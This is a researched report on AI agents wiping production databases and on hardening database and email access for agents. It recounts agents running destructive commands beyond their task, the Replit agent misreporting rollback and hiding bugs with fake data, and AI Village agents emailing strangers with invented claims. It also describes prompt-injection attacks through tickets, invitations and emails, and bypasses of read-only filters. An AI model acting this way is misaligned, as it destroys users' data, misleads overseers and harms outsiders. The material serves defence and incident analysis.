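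### Replit and SaaStr: a freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, where an agent writes software from a user's descriptions. After nine days, the agent deleted a database with 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, by SaaStr's count.

Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. Hackaday (2025) quotes a rule in the project's instruction file against making changes without explicit permission, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. These instructions did not change what the agent's credential allowed. Development work and live data shared one database, so when the agent ran a command meant to update the database's structure, the command wiped the live records. PocketOS had at least nominally separate environments, whereas SaaStr relied on instructions alone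 to protect its data from the agent.

According to Fortune (2025), the agent afterwards told Lemkin that rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, wouldn't work, but he then recovered the data himself. Hackaday had meanwhile reported as fact that Replit had no rollback feature. SaaStr calls the agent's behaviour deception, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollback, in which case its answer may have been a bad guess. A user who believed the agent could have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin had reason to be sceptical. NDTV reports that he had already complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports.

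Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that within days the company was introducing separate development and production databases, initially in beta. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads live data from a copy. The change took longer to reach apps on an older system, where an app and its copies could share one database. Replit shut down the last of these databases in June 2026.

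The agent can still reach live data indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies structural changes from development to production, including deleted columns and tables. It flags possible data loss and asks for approval first. The separation also covers only databases that Replit manages. If an app connects to an outside database through a stored password, that password's permissions determine what the agent could do there. SaaStr also doubts that a new planning mode, which lets users talk to the agent without changing anything, counts as an enforceable freeze.

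### DataTalks.Club: the wrong inventory

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the platform that DataTalks.Club used to run courses in data engineering and related subjects. DataTalks.Club's founder, Alexey Grigorev, was supervising the agent and describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a "state file". If that file is wrong, Terraform can duplicate infrastructure that already exists or delete infrastructure it should leave alone.

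Grigorev wanted to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Claude advised keeping it separate from the course platform, but he combined the two to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform found no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

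While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from his old computer so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. It then said that it couldn't finish the clean-up piece by piece and would use the Terraform command that destroys everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and didn't intervene. The command removed the network, the servers and a database with two and a half years of coursework, along with its automatic backups.

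Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan to get faster help, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS found a backup that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One of the restored tables held 1,943,200 rows.

The damage occurred when the agent swapped the state file and ran a much broader command than the task required. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake explains only the earlier duplicates, which did no harm. A request for permission might not have helped, because Grigorev had seen the agent's plan and found it reasonable. A list of what the command would destroy, including the production database, would have given him better grounds to refuse.

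Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He keeps backups outside Terraform's control and tests every day that one of them can be restored. He also switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, but notes that someone with command-line access can switch it off. If an agent's credentials allow it to do the same, the protection slows the agent down but can't be relied on to stop it.

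### Claude Opus 5: a comparison that erased a database

In July 2026, a developer connected an agent running Claude Opus 5 to a personal web project's live database, which was hosted on Supabase. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the developer had let the agent explore the code, run commands and fix problems with the database's structure by itself.

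The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure, to compare two versions of that structure. Prisma needed a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties before use, but the agent gave it the address of the live one. Prisma reset all 22 tables, erasing users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It then began to rebuild the structure from outdated files, which didn't include two of the tables. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the event to 28 July and says that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

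In this case the agent ran a comparison that deleted data as a side effect of one setting, whereas the commands that caused the losses at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club were openly destructive. A harness that asks for approval only when it recognises a delete command could easily have let the comparison through, and a person reading an approval prompt would have recognised the danger only if they knew how Prisma uses a shadow database. Giving the agent a credential only for a test copy would have prevented the loss without relying on the harness or the reviewer.

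### The dispute over fault

Crane says the model broke explicit rules in both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. He adds that he was already paying for Anthropic's flagship model, so he couldn't have bought a better one. However, the only rule on destructive actions quoted in his post prohibits irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. A careful colleague would have applied the rule more widely, but the case for a literal breach is weaker than Crane suggests. His stronger complaint is that the agent deleted something nobody had asked it to delete.

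If the model is mainly at fault, AI companies should train and test agents to stop and ask when a credential fails, and harness makers should block destructive calls that the user didn't request. Switching to another company's model wouldn't be enough. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user tells Google that an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro wiped a Supabase database while troubleshooting an administrator's access.

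Crane calls Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's, because its broad tokens and unconfirmed deletions put every customer at risk. Railway says its API did what programmers expect, carrying out an authenticated request as it would for any script. Akamai's documentation supports part of that defence, since it shows that immediate deletion is not unique to Railway. But convention is a weak argument when Railway's own dashboard already had a safer way to delete. Abdelwahab accepts that destructive actions need to be reversible and that a token's scope should match its task.

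Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, extends this criticism to database software. Writing for Prisma, he describes such losses as "tool failures" and notes that error messages often name the option that overrides a warning, and an agent trying to complete its task may then use it. Prisma 8, the current version, has no shadow database or reset command. Madden is promoting his company's product, but his argument counts against its earlier versions. He also concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the database credentials from connecting directly and running any command.

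The customer is partly to blame for leaving the key unprotected. Speaking to ABC News, Cooper blamed a customer's AI that was "granted a fully permission API token". A commenter in sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, says other customers should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key in a random file. The Freedom of the Press Foundation blames the loss partly on a decision to give the agent access to production. But Crane says nobody made that decision knowingly, because Railway didn't warn customers what the domain token could do. Grigorev, who knowingly let an agent run Terraform, says his own incident was his fault. On this view, customers should keep production keys off machines where agents run, find out what each token permits and hold backups that those tokens can't delete.

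PocketOS would have kept its data if the agent had stopped when the credential failed, if the token hadn't been able to delete volumes, or if the token hadn't been in the file. All three parties contributed, but Railway's changes probably do the most good, because its delay on deletions protects every customer, including those who leave keys in files. Customers can't redesign the API or retrain the model, but they can remove keys from their files and keep an independent backup.

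### Why the confession proves little

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed instead of verifying and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record, in writing", but the text is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. The model was answering an accusing question and had its rules and the disastrous result to work from, which is enough to produce a plausible apology whatever led to the original call. The apology even counted the rule about git commands as broken.

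Models also tend to blame themselves. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to guess an author's age, then revealed the answer and asked them to explain their guesses. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. The model that described its own bias most fluently was also the most affected by it. Guessing an author's age is very different from managing a database, but if models almost always accept blame, an agent's admission of fault does little to show whether the agent decided badly or the tool was badly designed.

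The questions put to an agent also influence its answers. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin asked Replit's agent to write a grovelling apology to the company's support team. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent rated the disaster's severity at 95 out of 100 when prompted for a score, and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Several news reports repeated the agent's claim of panic as though it were an established cause.

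Investigators can use a model's explanations of its actions as leads. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations help predict their behaviour on average, although about 7% of those from leading models were misleading enough to make every predictor wrong. In the PocketOS case, investigators could use the agent's log of tool calls to test its statement that it hadn't checked the volume. Railway provided the more useful facts, such as the token's scope and the missing delay.

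## Making read-only database access hold

Many database tasks don't need write access. The employee who wanted the test customers out of the sales figures could have asked for a report that excludes them, which an agent can produce without changing any data. If an agent with read-only access misreads the request, the report will be wrong, but the customers at Contest Media will keep their accounts.

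An agent with "read-only" access may still be able to write to the database. The label may refer to a sentence in the model's instructions, a filter in the MCP server or a permission in the database, and some of these are much easier to bypass than others.

### Five places to enforce it

SQL, the language of most business databases, has separate commands for reading and writing. SELECT reads rows, UPDATE changes them and DROP removes a whole table. A transaction is a group of commands that the database treats as one unit. A replica is a server that continuously copies the main one.

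The table below lists the restrictions from weakest to strongest and shows what would happen to each command in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. For the first three restrictions, the server is assumed to log in as the owner of the customer table, so the database would otherwise permit all three commands.

| Where "read-only" applies | SELECT | UPDATE | DROP | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
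| Instruction to the model | Succeeds | Succeeds if the model issues it | Succeeds if the model issues it | Nothing outside the model checks the command |
| Check on the query's text | Succeeds | Fails if the check recognises it | Fails if the check recognises it | The database accepts whatever passes the check |
| Read-only transaction opened by the MCP server | Succeeds | Fails while the transaction is open | Fails while the transaction is open | The database refuses writes in this mode, but the credential permits them outside it |
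| Database role without write grants | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | The role may not change rows and doesn't own the table |
| Separate replica | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | The replica takes changes only from the main server |

An instruction not to write is the weakest safeguard because only the model enforces it. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) review the losses at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* and note that the agents' instructions prevented none of them. Such an instruction may still make an agent try to write less often, and it is easy to add.

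### Checks on the query's text

The next option is a program that reads each query before it runs and rejects the dangerous ones. *AgentNLQ* (2026), a paper on an agent that turns plain-language questions into SQL, describes a typical filter, which blocks nine kinds of statement, including insert, update, delete and drop. Such a filter is easy to add because it requires no change to the database. But it has to interpret the text exactly as the database will, because an attacker needs only one difference to get past it.

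The MCP server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data, validates queries before running them, but Akamai's security researchers found a way past the validation while reviewing about 300 official MCP servers with an AI-assisted tool. The server inserted the database name from the tool call into the final statement without checking it, and the validator examined only the first part of that statement. An attacker with access to a connected client could therefore run any command the server's own credential allowed.

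Apache issued a patch on 30 December 2025, about a month after Akamai reported the flaw. Apache's advisory, *CVE-2025-66335* (Chen, 2026), rates the flaw's severity as moderate and confirms that version 0.6.1 fixes it. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Doris-Mcp-Server package* lists an earlier flaw in the same server, fixed in version 0.6.0, that let users with read-only accounts make changes. *CVE-2025-66336* (Kirs, 2026) reports another flaw, in the server's metadata queries, which was also fixed in 0.6.1. Operators therefore need at least version 0.6.1, but the database would have rejected unauthorised changes from an account without write permission, whichever version of the server was running.

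Akamai also reviewed StarTree's server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database. The server's validator checked only that a query began with SELECT, and the server required no login over HTTP. StarTree added a login option in October 2025, which makes the flaw harder to exploit, but Akamai says the weak check is still in the code.

Vendors have become more open about the limits of these checks. In September 2026, AWS fixed a flaw in its MCP server for MySQL that let some statements past the read-only check. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) calls the server's read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says the database user's permissions are the effective boundary. Checks that analyse a query's grammatical structure can fail too. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* describes one that overlooked functions in a query's FROM clause, which exposed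 files on the server but did not allow writing.

Text checks do better against honest mistakes. Kaya and colleagues wrote a library of 22 typical database mistakes and ran them by script on four database systems, with no model involved. They compared a pattern-based filter with a least-privilege role that could change rows but not drop tables. The filter did as well as the role in five of nine classes of mistake, better in three and worse in one. The comparison favors the filter, because the researchers wrote it alongside the mistakes it had to catch. The role also had to allow changes to data, whereas a read-only role would have blocked the mistaken deletions and updates too. A filter is therefore a reasonable extra layer against accidents, but the disclosed flaws are a strong reason not to rely on it alone.

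Another approach is to stop accepting free-form SQL. With the SQL MCP Server from Microsoft (2026), an administrator lists the tables, views and stored procedures that the agent may use and sets the permitted operations for each role. The agent can request only what is on the list. This suits routine look-ups better than open-ended analysis.

### The SQLite server that nobody patched

Anthropic published a reference MCP server for SQLite, a database stored in a single file, as sample code to show developers how the protocol works. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* reports that this server inserted user input directly into SQL statements, so an attacker's text could become part of the command. Programmers have known how to prevent this flaw, called SQL injection, for decades. The standard remedy is to send the command and the user's values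 to the database separately.

Trend Micro illustrates the consequences with an invented support desk. An attacker submits a customer ticket whose text exploits an ordinary software flaw to create a second ticket. The second ticket is already marked "open", so it skips the screening that pending tickets go through. The agent that handles open tickets then follows a prompt injection in the second ticket and emails customer data to the attacker.

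Trend Micro reported the flaw in June 2025, two weeks after Anthropic had archived the code. Anthropic replied that the report was "out of scope" because the repository was an archived demonstration, and that it planned no patch. Trend Micro acknowledges that the code was clearly labelled as a reference and not intended for production. According to the Model Context Protocol website, archived servers are no longer maintained and remain available only for historical reference.

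Anthropic's position is a reasonable account of what it had promised, but it doesn't help people already running the code. Developers had copied the repository more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it, and each copy keeps the flaw until its owner fixes it. Trend Micro thinks many copies are probably in production but gives no count, and some copies on GitHub may never have been run. Owners can fix their copies by following Trend Micro's published checklist.

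SQLite also has no user accounts, as Kaya and colleagues point out, so an administrator can't create a read-only role, which is one of the stronger restrictions. The nearest equivalents are opening the database file in read-only mode and giving the server's operating-system account read-only permission for that file.

### A read-only transaction that the caller could end

Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL had a better design. It opened a read-only transaction before each query and cancelled it afterwards, so the database itself rejected writes, however the query was worded. According to the *SET TRANSACTION* page of PostgreSQL's manual, this mode blocks UPDATE, DELETE, DROP and most other commands that change data, apart from some operations on temporary tables, though the database may still write to disk.

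PostgreSQL enforced read-only mode correctly, but the server let callers leave it. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found that the server accepted several commands in one call. One command could end the read-only transaction, and the commands after it then ran with the credential's full permissions. In Datadog's example, the requester is an ordinary user of a chatbot connected to the database, who needs no access to the server itself.

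The repair allows only one command per call and closes the connection afterwards. Its distribution was uneven:

- A researcher first reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Datadog found it independently and sent Anthropic a patch in April 2025.
- Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the server, released the fix on the day Datadog submitted it.
- Anthropic fixed the source code on 29 May 2025 and archived the project the same day.
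- The packages that people actually install, on the download services npm and Docker Hub, never received Anthropic's fix, at least up to Datadog's report that August.

The unfixed npm package was still getting about 21,000 downloads a week at the time. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of affected databases was probably much smaller. Anyone who inherits such a set-up should check which package it installs, because a fix in the source code doesn't mean the installed version is safe.

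### Roles and replicas

A database role is an account with its own permissions. A role that can't write limits the damage on all three routes to harm. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) calls a dedicated role with only the necessary privileges "the strongest control". For read-only use, it recommends granting the role permission to connect, use the relevant groups of tables and run SELECT on them.

The flaw behind that advice was in the read-only mode of AWS's PostgreSQL server, which failed to block a certain kind of statement. An attacker could plant text that exploited this to run operating-system commands on the database's host. But this affected only self-managed databases where the server logged in as a superuser, an account with unlimited rights, or had special permission to run programs. If the server had used an ordinary role, the database would have rejected the statement. AWS fixed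 the flaw in version 1.1.7.

A role that can't drop tables but can still delete rows offers much less protection. Kaya and colleagues also ran live agents, driven by six small models, through thousands of tasks containing hazards. In PostgreSQL, MySQL and two other systems, the least-privilege role mainly stopped agents from dropping a backup copy of a table. Losses of original rows barely changed, and between a third and a little over half of them came from agents following a planted instruction to delete rows. These figures come from an analysis that the researchers added after seeing their first results, and larger models may behave differently, but the database will run any deletion the role permits, whichever model issues it.

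Even a role without write grants can change data through a function, a small program stored in the database. Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, notes in its documentation that a SELECT can call a function that writes. PostgreSQL normally runs a function with the caller's permissions, so a write by a read-only role fails. But a developer can define a function to run with its owner's permissions, and a read-only role allowed to call it can then write through it, which is another case of Hardy's confused deputy.

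A read-only transaction would block that write, so it makes sense to combine the two restrictions. AWS advises making read-only transactions the default for the role. But an individual transaction can override that default, according to PostgreSQL's manual, so the setting helps more against accidents than against someone who controls the query. An administrator should also check which functions the role may call.

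Many published MCP servers request far more than a read-only role. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the privileges requested in the set-up instructions of 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases with the operations in their code. For 207 of them (81.5%), the instructions requested more than the code appeared to need. One server's instructions recommended a superuser account, although its code only read three tables of metadata. The researchers also found 46 repositories containing database credentials that looked like working ones rather than placeholders.

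The 81.5% figure describes what set-up instructions advise, and a careful administrator may have ignored that advice in an actual installation. The figure may also be somewhat high, because the comparison couldn't include queries that a server receives only while running. Still, someone who follows the set-up guide as written will often give a reporting tool permission to delete tables.

Sharing one account among several servers is also a problem, because the database can't distinguish a reporting tool from a maintenance tool if both use the same login. Ma and colleagues built a program, also called MAP, that runs on the same machine as the MCP servers and sets a maximum permission level for each one (read, write or administer). It inspects outgoing database commands and blocks any that exceed that level. In tests it added 28 microseconds to the average query and cut median throughput by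 13.6%. MAP still has to infer what a command does from its text, and the paper describes separate, minimal accounts as a strong baseline, so it makes more sense to use MAP alongside a restricted role than in place of one.

A role also restricts only what happens inside the database. Supabase's MCP server, for instance, includes tools for pausing a project and deleting a development branch, neither of which needs SQL. When a user turns on read-only mode, the server logs in as a read-only database user and, according to Supabase's project page, disables the other tools that make changes. A server that only switched to a read-only login could still do damage through those other tools, even though its database access was read-only.

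An agent connected to a replica can't change a row, even with a credential that owns every table, because the replica accepts changes only from the main server. Replit's agent now reads live data from a copy for this reason. The protection fails if the agent also has a credential for the main server. A replica is no substitute for a backup, and its data is as sensitive as the original's.

### The Supabase demonstration

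In July 2025, the AI security company General Analysis published a demonstration of an attack that used database writes to steal data instead of destroying it. The set-up relied on row-level security, a PostgreSQL feature that sets which rows of a table each role may see or change. Ordinary permissions cover the whole table, but row-level security can let a customer query the ticket table and get only their own tickets. The same feature could confine the agent in the running example to customer accounts with a "test" flag, so that its search pattern could never delete Contest Media's account.

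*When AI Has Root*, by the security vendor Pomerium, describes the three roles in the demonstration. Customers could create only their own tickets and messages. Human support staff could read and answer tickets but could not access sensitive tables. The developer's agent, running in Cursor, used a service role that bypasses row-level security by design and could run any command on any table.

The attacker filed a support ticket containing instructions addressed to the agent. When the developer asked the agent to list recent tickets, the agent read the instructions, copied the contents of a private table of access tokens and added them to the ticket as a new message. The attacker could then read the tokens through the ordinary customer page, without anyone having broken a database permission.

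In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison describes the attack as an example of what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to instructions from strangers and a way to send data out. A single MCP server provided all three. The attacker could see only their own ticket, so the agent had to leak the tokens by writing them to that ticket in the database. In read-only mode, the agent might still have read the tokens, but it couldn't have added them to the ticket. Willison notes that Supabase's documentation already recommended that mode, though he wanted much clearer warnings about the attack.

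Supabase replied in September 2025 with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, which says that no customer had reported a leak through an MCP server and that row-level security remained "fully enforced". It adds that a server may run with higher privileges, as this one did. These statements are accurate, but the one about privileges matters more when judging a deployment, because row-level security does not restrict a role that is exempt from it.

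The company had also begun wrapping query results in warnings that tell the model not to follow instructions in the results, and had experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It concluded that these measures only reduced the risk, and that the real fix was for developers to connect agents to test databases or anonymised copies, never directly to production data.

Supabase has since softened that advice. In May 2026, it still told users in its documentation not to connect the server to production. By November it allowed a connection when the task requires production evidence, provided the user limits the server to one project, turns on read-only mode and enables only the necessary groups of tools. Users can now create access tokens with narrower permissions. Outside read-only mode, the server may ask for confirmation before it runs SQL that it recognises as destructive. Supabase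 warns that this check can miss some operations and that some client programs answer such requests automatically.

The November advice is more realistic than the May version, because an agent investigating a fault in production often needs production data. It also makes the settings more important, because forgetting read-only mode now puts live customer data at risk instead of a test database.

Datadog, Akamai, Trend Micro and General Analysis reported flaws and demonstrations, but none reported an attacker using these weaknesses to wipe a production database. In the deletions at PocketOS and elsewhere, the agents had write credentials, and no attacker or broken read-only mode was involved. For most organisations, replacing a write credential with a read-only one will therefore prevent more damage than fixing an obscure flaw in a filter.

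### What a read-only role does not prevent

A read-only role stops an agent from leaking data by writing it to the database, but an agent with an email or web tool can still send data out. In Trend Micro's support-desk scenario, the customer data left by email, so blocking all database writes after the planted ticket arrived wouldn't have stopped the leak. Supabase's server also has a tool for sending feedback to the company, an easily overlooked route that read-only mode turns off. The more reliable protection is to limit what the role can read, by excluding sensitive tables and columns or applying row-level security.

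A database that an agent can only read may contain credentials that would let it write. Kaya and colleagues planted a superuser's credential in an application table and found that agents with restricted roles used it in 24 of 4,032 trials. The rate varied widely between models. Qwen3.5-9B used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. In most of these cases, the agent had already had a command refused and was trying to make a change that its own role didn't permit. Administrators should therefore search the tables for passwords and keys before granting read access.

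Restricting the role also doesn't verify who is calling. Akamai found that a tool in Alibaba's MCP server for its database service returned information about table structures to anyone who could reach it over the network. The tool only read data, so a ban on writing would not have prevented this. Alibaba decided in November 2025 not to fix the flaw.

Reading can also disrupt a service. A query that combines several large tables without a useful filter can occupy the database for minutes and slow the application for everyone else. Running the agent's queries on a replica moves that load away from customers, and a time limit stops the slowest ones. But Datadog showed that the reference PostgreSQL server reused connections between calls, so one user could change a connection's time limit and make other people's queries fail. Opening a new connection for each call prevents this, but a restricted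 role doesn't, because PostgreSQL lets ordinary users change the time limit for their own session.

Permissions don't make the agent's answers correct, either. Row-level security can even introduce errors, because PostgreSQL leaves out the hidden rows without a warning, and an agent may report the total for the visible customers as the total for all of them. In the running example, a sales report that excludes every email address containing "test" omits 372 real customers along with the 40 invented ones. The company may still cut a product that was selling well because of that report, even though the database is intact.

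## Giving an agent a mailbox

A read-only database role doesn't limit what an agent can do with an email tool, such as writing to strangers in the company's name or deleting its owner's correspondence.

### Reading, sending and deleting

Reading, sending and deleting mail are separate permissions, though people often grant all three at once. An agent that reads mail can expose its owner's secrets, including verification codes and password-reset links. An agent that deletes mail mainly harms its owner, who may be able to recover the messages. Sending mail can harm outsiders and can't be undone, since "undo send" buttons only hold a message for a few seconds.

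A mail service can divide access to a mailbox quite finely. Google's developer documentation lists 14 permissions that a program can request for Gmail, and five of them cover most of what an agent might do.

| Gmail permission | Read | Send | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No |
| gmail.send | No | Yes | No |
| gmail.compose | Drafts only | Yes | Drafts only |
| gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | To the trash only |
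| mail.google.com | Yes | Yes | Permanently, bypassing the trash |

Every permission on the list that lets an agent write drafts also lets it send them. A separate settings permission lets a program create filters. A filter keeps acting on new mail after the agent's session ends, so one bad filter could hide a supplier's messages for months.

Many ready-made email integrations let an agent send mail as well as read it. Google's MCP server for Gmail, for example, has tools to search, read, send and forward mail, manage filters and move messages to the trash. Someone who connects it only to get summaries may therefore also let the agent send mail, unless they turn off the sending tools or restrict the credential.

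### What "spam relay" can mean

An email usually passes through several servers on its way to the recipient. A mail relay is a server that passes on mail for others. A well-run relay first checks that the sender has an account or belongs to its network. An open relay skips that check. Spammers value open relays because their messages then come from a server that other mail systems may trust, and the server's owner gets the complaints.

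People may use "spam relay" for three different events involving agents. Outsiders may send email through a tool that doesn't check who they are, planted instructions may lead an assistant to email its user's contacts, or an agent may conclude that its goal requires writing to strangers. Only the first closely resembles an open relay, and a login check would help only in that case.

### AgenticMail: a mail tool without a login

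AgenticMail is software that gives AI agents real email addresses and phone numbers. Its MCP server has an optional mode that accepts requests over a network. In that mode, the server did not check who was sending the requests, according to *CVE-2026-50287* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. INCIBE lists the flaw's severity as 8.7 out of 10.

The missing check was serious because the server attached its own master key to the requests it forwarded, and AgenticMail reserves its administrative functions for holders of a master key. Anyone who could reach the server could therefore use those functions without knowing the key, which made the server a confused deputy. OSV's *GHSA-63gr-g7jc-v8rg* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists functions for setting up a mail relay, adding an email domain, deleting agents and sending a test message.

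The people who reported the flaw confirmed it with a harmless function that only returns set-up advice. They didn't demonstrate bulk mailing, and neither entry mentions a real attack, but the list of functions suggests that an attacker could have used an exposed installation to send spam.

Version 0.9.27 fixes the flaw. The report also recommends that the server accept connections only from its own computer by default and turn off the master-key functions when callers don't have to log in. Both are sensible defaults for any mail tool.

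### Planted instructions that spread by mail

An assistant that reads strangers' messages and can write to its user's contacts could, in principle, pass a planted instruction on to those contacts, whose assistants might then do the same. Security researchers call software that spreads this way a worm. An early example is Morris II, from 2024, which *Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes as an AI worm that moves between different AI applications.

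Their own study tested Google's Gemini assistants. The attacker sends an email, calendar invitation or shared document containing instructions, which take effect when the user later asks Gemini about their messages, events or files. The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks, including some in which Gemini deleted calendar events, opened an apartment's windows or streamed video of the user over Zoom. They also list "spamming", but the published example only changes the text that Gemini shows the user. The study is strong evidence that a stranger could use an invitation to operate someone else's tools, but it doesn't show Gemini emailing the user's contacts.

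After the researchers reported the attacks in February 2025, Google required the user's approval for more of the risky operations, improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. The researchers had rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical, and they estimate that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, which understates the study because the researchers ran the attacks on Google's actual products, although they reported no victims.

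A worm can also spread through an assistant that sends no mail. *ZombieAgent*, a January 2026 report by the security company Radware, describes an email with planted instructions for ChatGPT, which the user had connected to Gmail. ChatGPT collected addresses from the user's inbox and leaked them to a server the attacker controlled, which then sent the same email to each address. An approval prompt for outgoing mail would not have appeared, because ChatGPT only read messages and opened links.

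OpenAI had already restricted how ChatGPT opens links to prevent such leaks, but Radware found a way around the restriction. Radware reported it on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, though Radware doesn't describe the fix. Radware reports a 100% success rate for an improved version of the attack but doesn't say how many times it tried. Still, one success is enough to show that an assistant that can read a mailbox and open web pages may be able to send data out, even without permission to send mail.

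### AI Village: unwanted mail without an attacker

AI Village is a public experiment by Sage, a non-profit, in which agents built on models from several companies work on open-ended goals. Each agent has a computer, internet access and a Google Workspace account with Gmail. In late 2025, the agents wrote to many strangers without any attacker telling them to.

Two of their goals that autumn were to reduce global poverty and to create a popular daily puzzle game. Four Claude models promoted the results, a benefits eligibility checker and a word game, by email. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that they tried to send about 300 emails to NGOs and game journalists within two weeks. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the models had invented most of the addresses. The post originally said the agents "sent" about 300, and Willison (2025) quotes that wording in *How Rob Pike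 got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*.

Most of the emails contained factual errors, though Tekofsky gives no exact count. The charity Heifer International had turned down the benefits tool in two replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The agents exaggerated the claim as they repeated it, and Claude Opus 4.1 eventually told other organisations that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally, although Opus's own notes recorded the rejection. The agents also made up testimonials and user numbers for the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with seven emails that Tekofsky considers truthful.

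In the week of Christmas, the organisers asked the agents for "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness as you can". An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that someone appreciated it. AI Digest's record of the week, *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), includes a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. According to the summary, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and educators. One tally had reached 157 acts by Christmas Day, but the agents had received only one confirmed positive response. They had checked that each email appeared in the Sent folder, but this confirmed only that it had been sent.

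One email went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Willison used the project's public logs to reconstruct what happened. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the public record of a code change, filled in Gmail's form over several sessions, and then declared the act complete. Pike wrote in a public post that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied only "Stop" to the thank-you note he received.

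Adam Binksmith, AI Village's co-creator, replied that the agents hadn't been emailing many people until recently. He said they needed accounts so the project could study how well they handle real-world tasks, such as organising events. He thought the emails had probably wasted very little of anyone's time, but conceded that the organisers should probably have acted when the agents began writing to organisations about poverty. The organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. Tekofsky later acknowledged in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that some recipients had experienced the emails as spam.

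Willison mainly objects that the project let agents contact strangers without human review. He expects agents to make mistakes, so the errors matter less to him. The note to Pike supports his view, since its praise was broadly accurate and Pike was angry anyway. Checking outgoing emails only for accuracy would not have stopped it.

Willison also thought at first that the organisers should have disabled the agents' accounts instead of instructing them, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register for a free account elsewhere. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a message from a sender that describes itself as an autonomous Claude agent with a rented server and 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The sender claims to have set up its own mail server to write to Schneier. Only the message supports this story, but it is technically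 plausible. An agent with full control of a computer and open internet access can send email even when nobody has given it a mail tool.

Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes a review step that AI Village had added by June 2026. Before contacting people, agents must submit the recipient and the content for approval, and the organisers approve only messages that should be of substantial value to the recipient. Agents may still reply freely to people who wrote to them first. A person now decides whether to approve a message, as Willison wanted, but the agents keep their Gmail accounts and use the approval tool because they are instructed to.

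Agents have since begun to send unsolicited mail for commercial reasons. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reported that agents on a platform called iLands were doing useless tasks and then begging for money. *The Worst Spam Emails* (Tedium, 2026) describes half a dozen emails, received in two days, from iLands agents offering to do research. The agents needed income to buy more tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. *When the Senders Are Machines* (Kgomo) describes an iLands email that criticised a publishing tool's marketing and offered to write a memo about it.

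According to iLands' documentation, agents can have their own email addresses and contact people if their permissions allow it, so this mail may not result from a misreading. If a company tells an agent to earn enough to cover its costs and lets it email strangers, unwanted offers are a predictable result. In that case, the person who sets the goal can prevent them more easily than whoever trains the model.

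### Summer Yue's inbox

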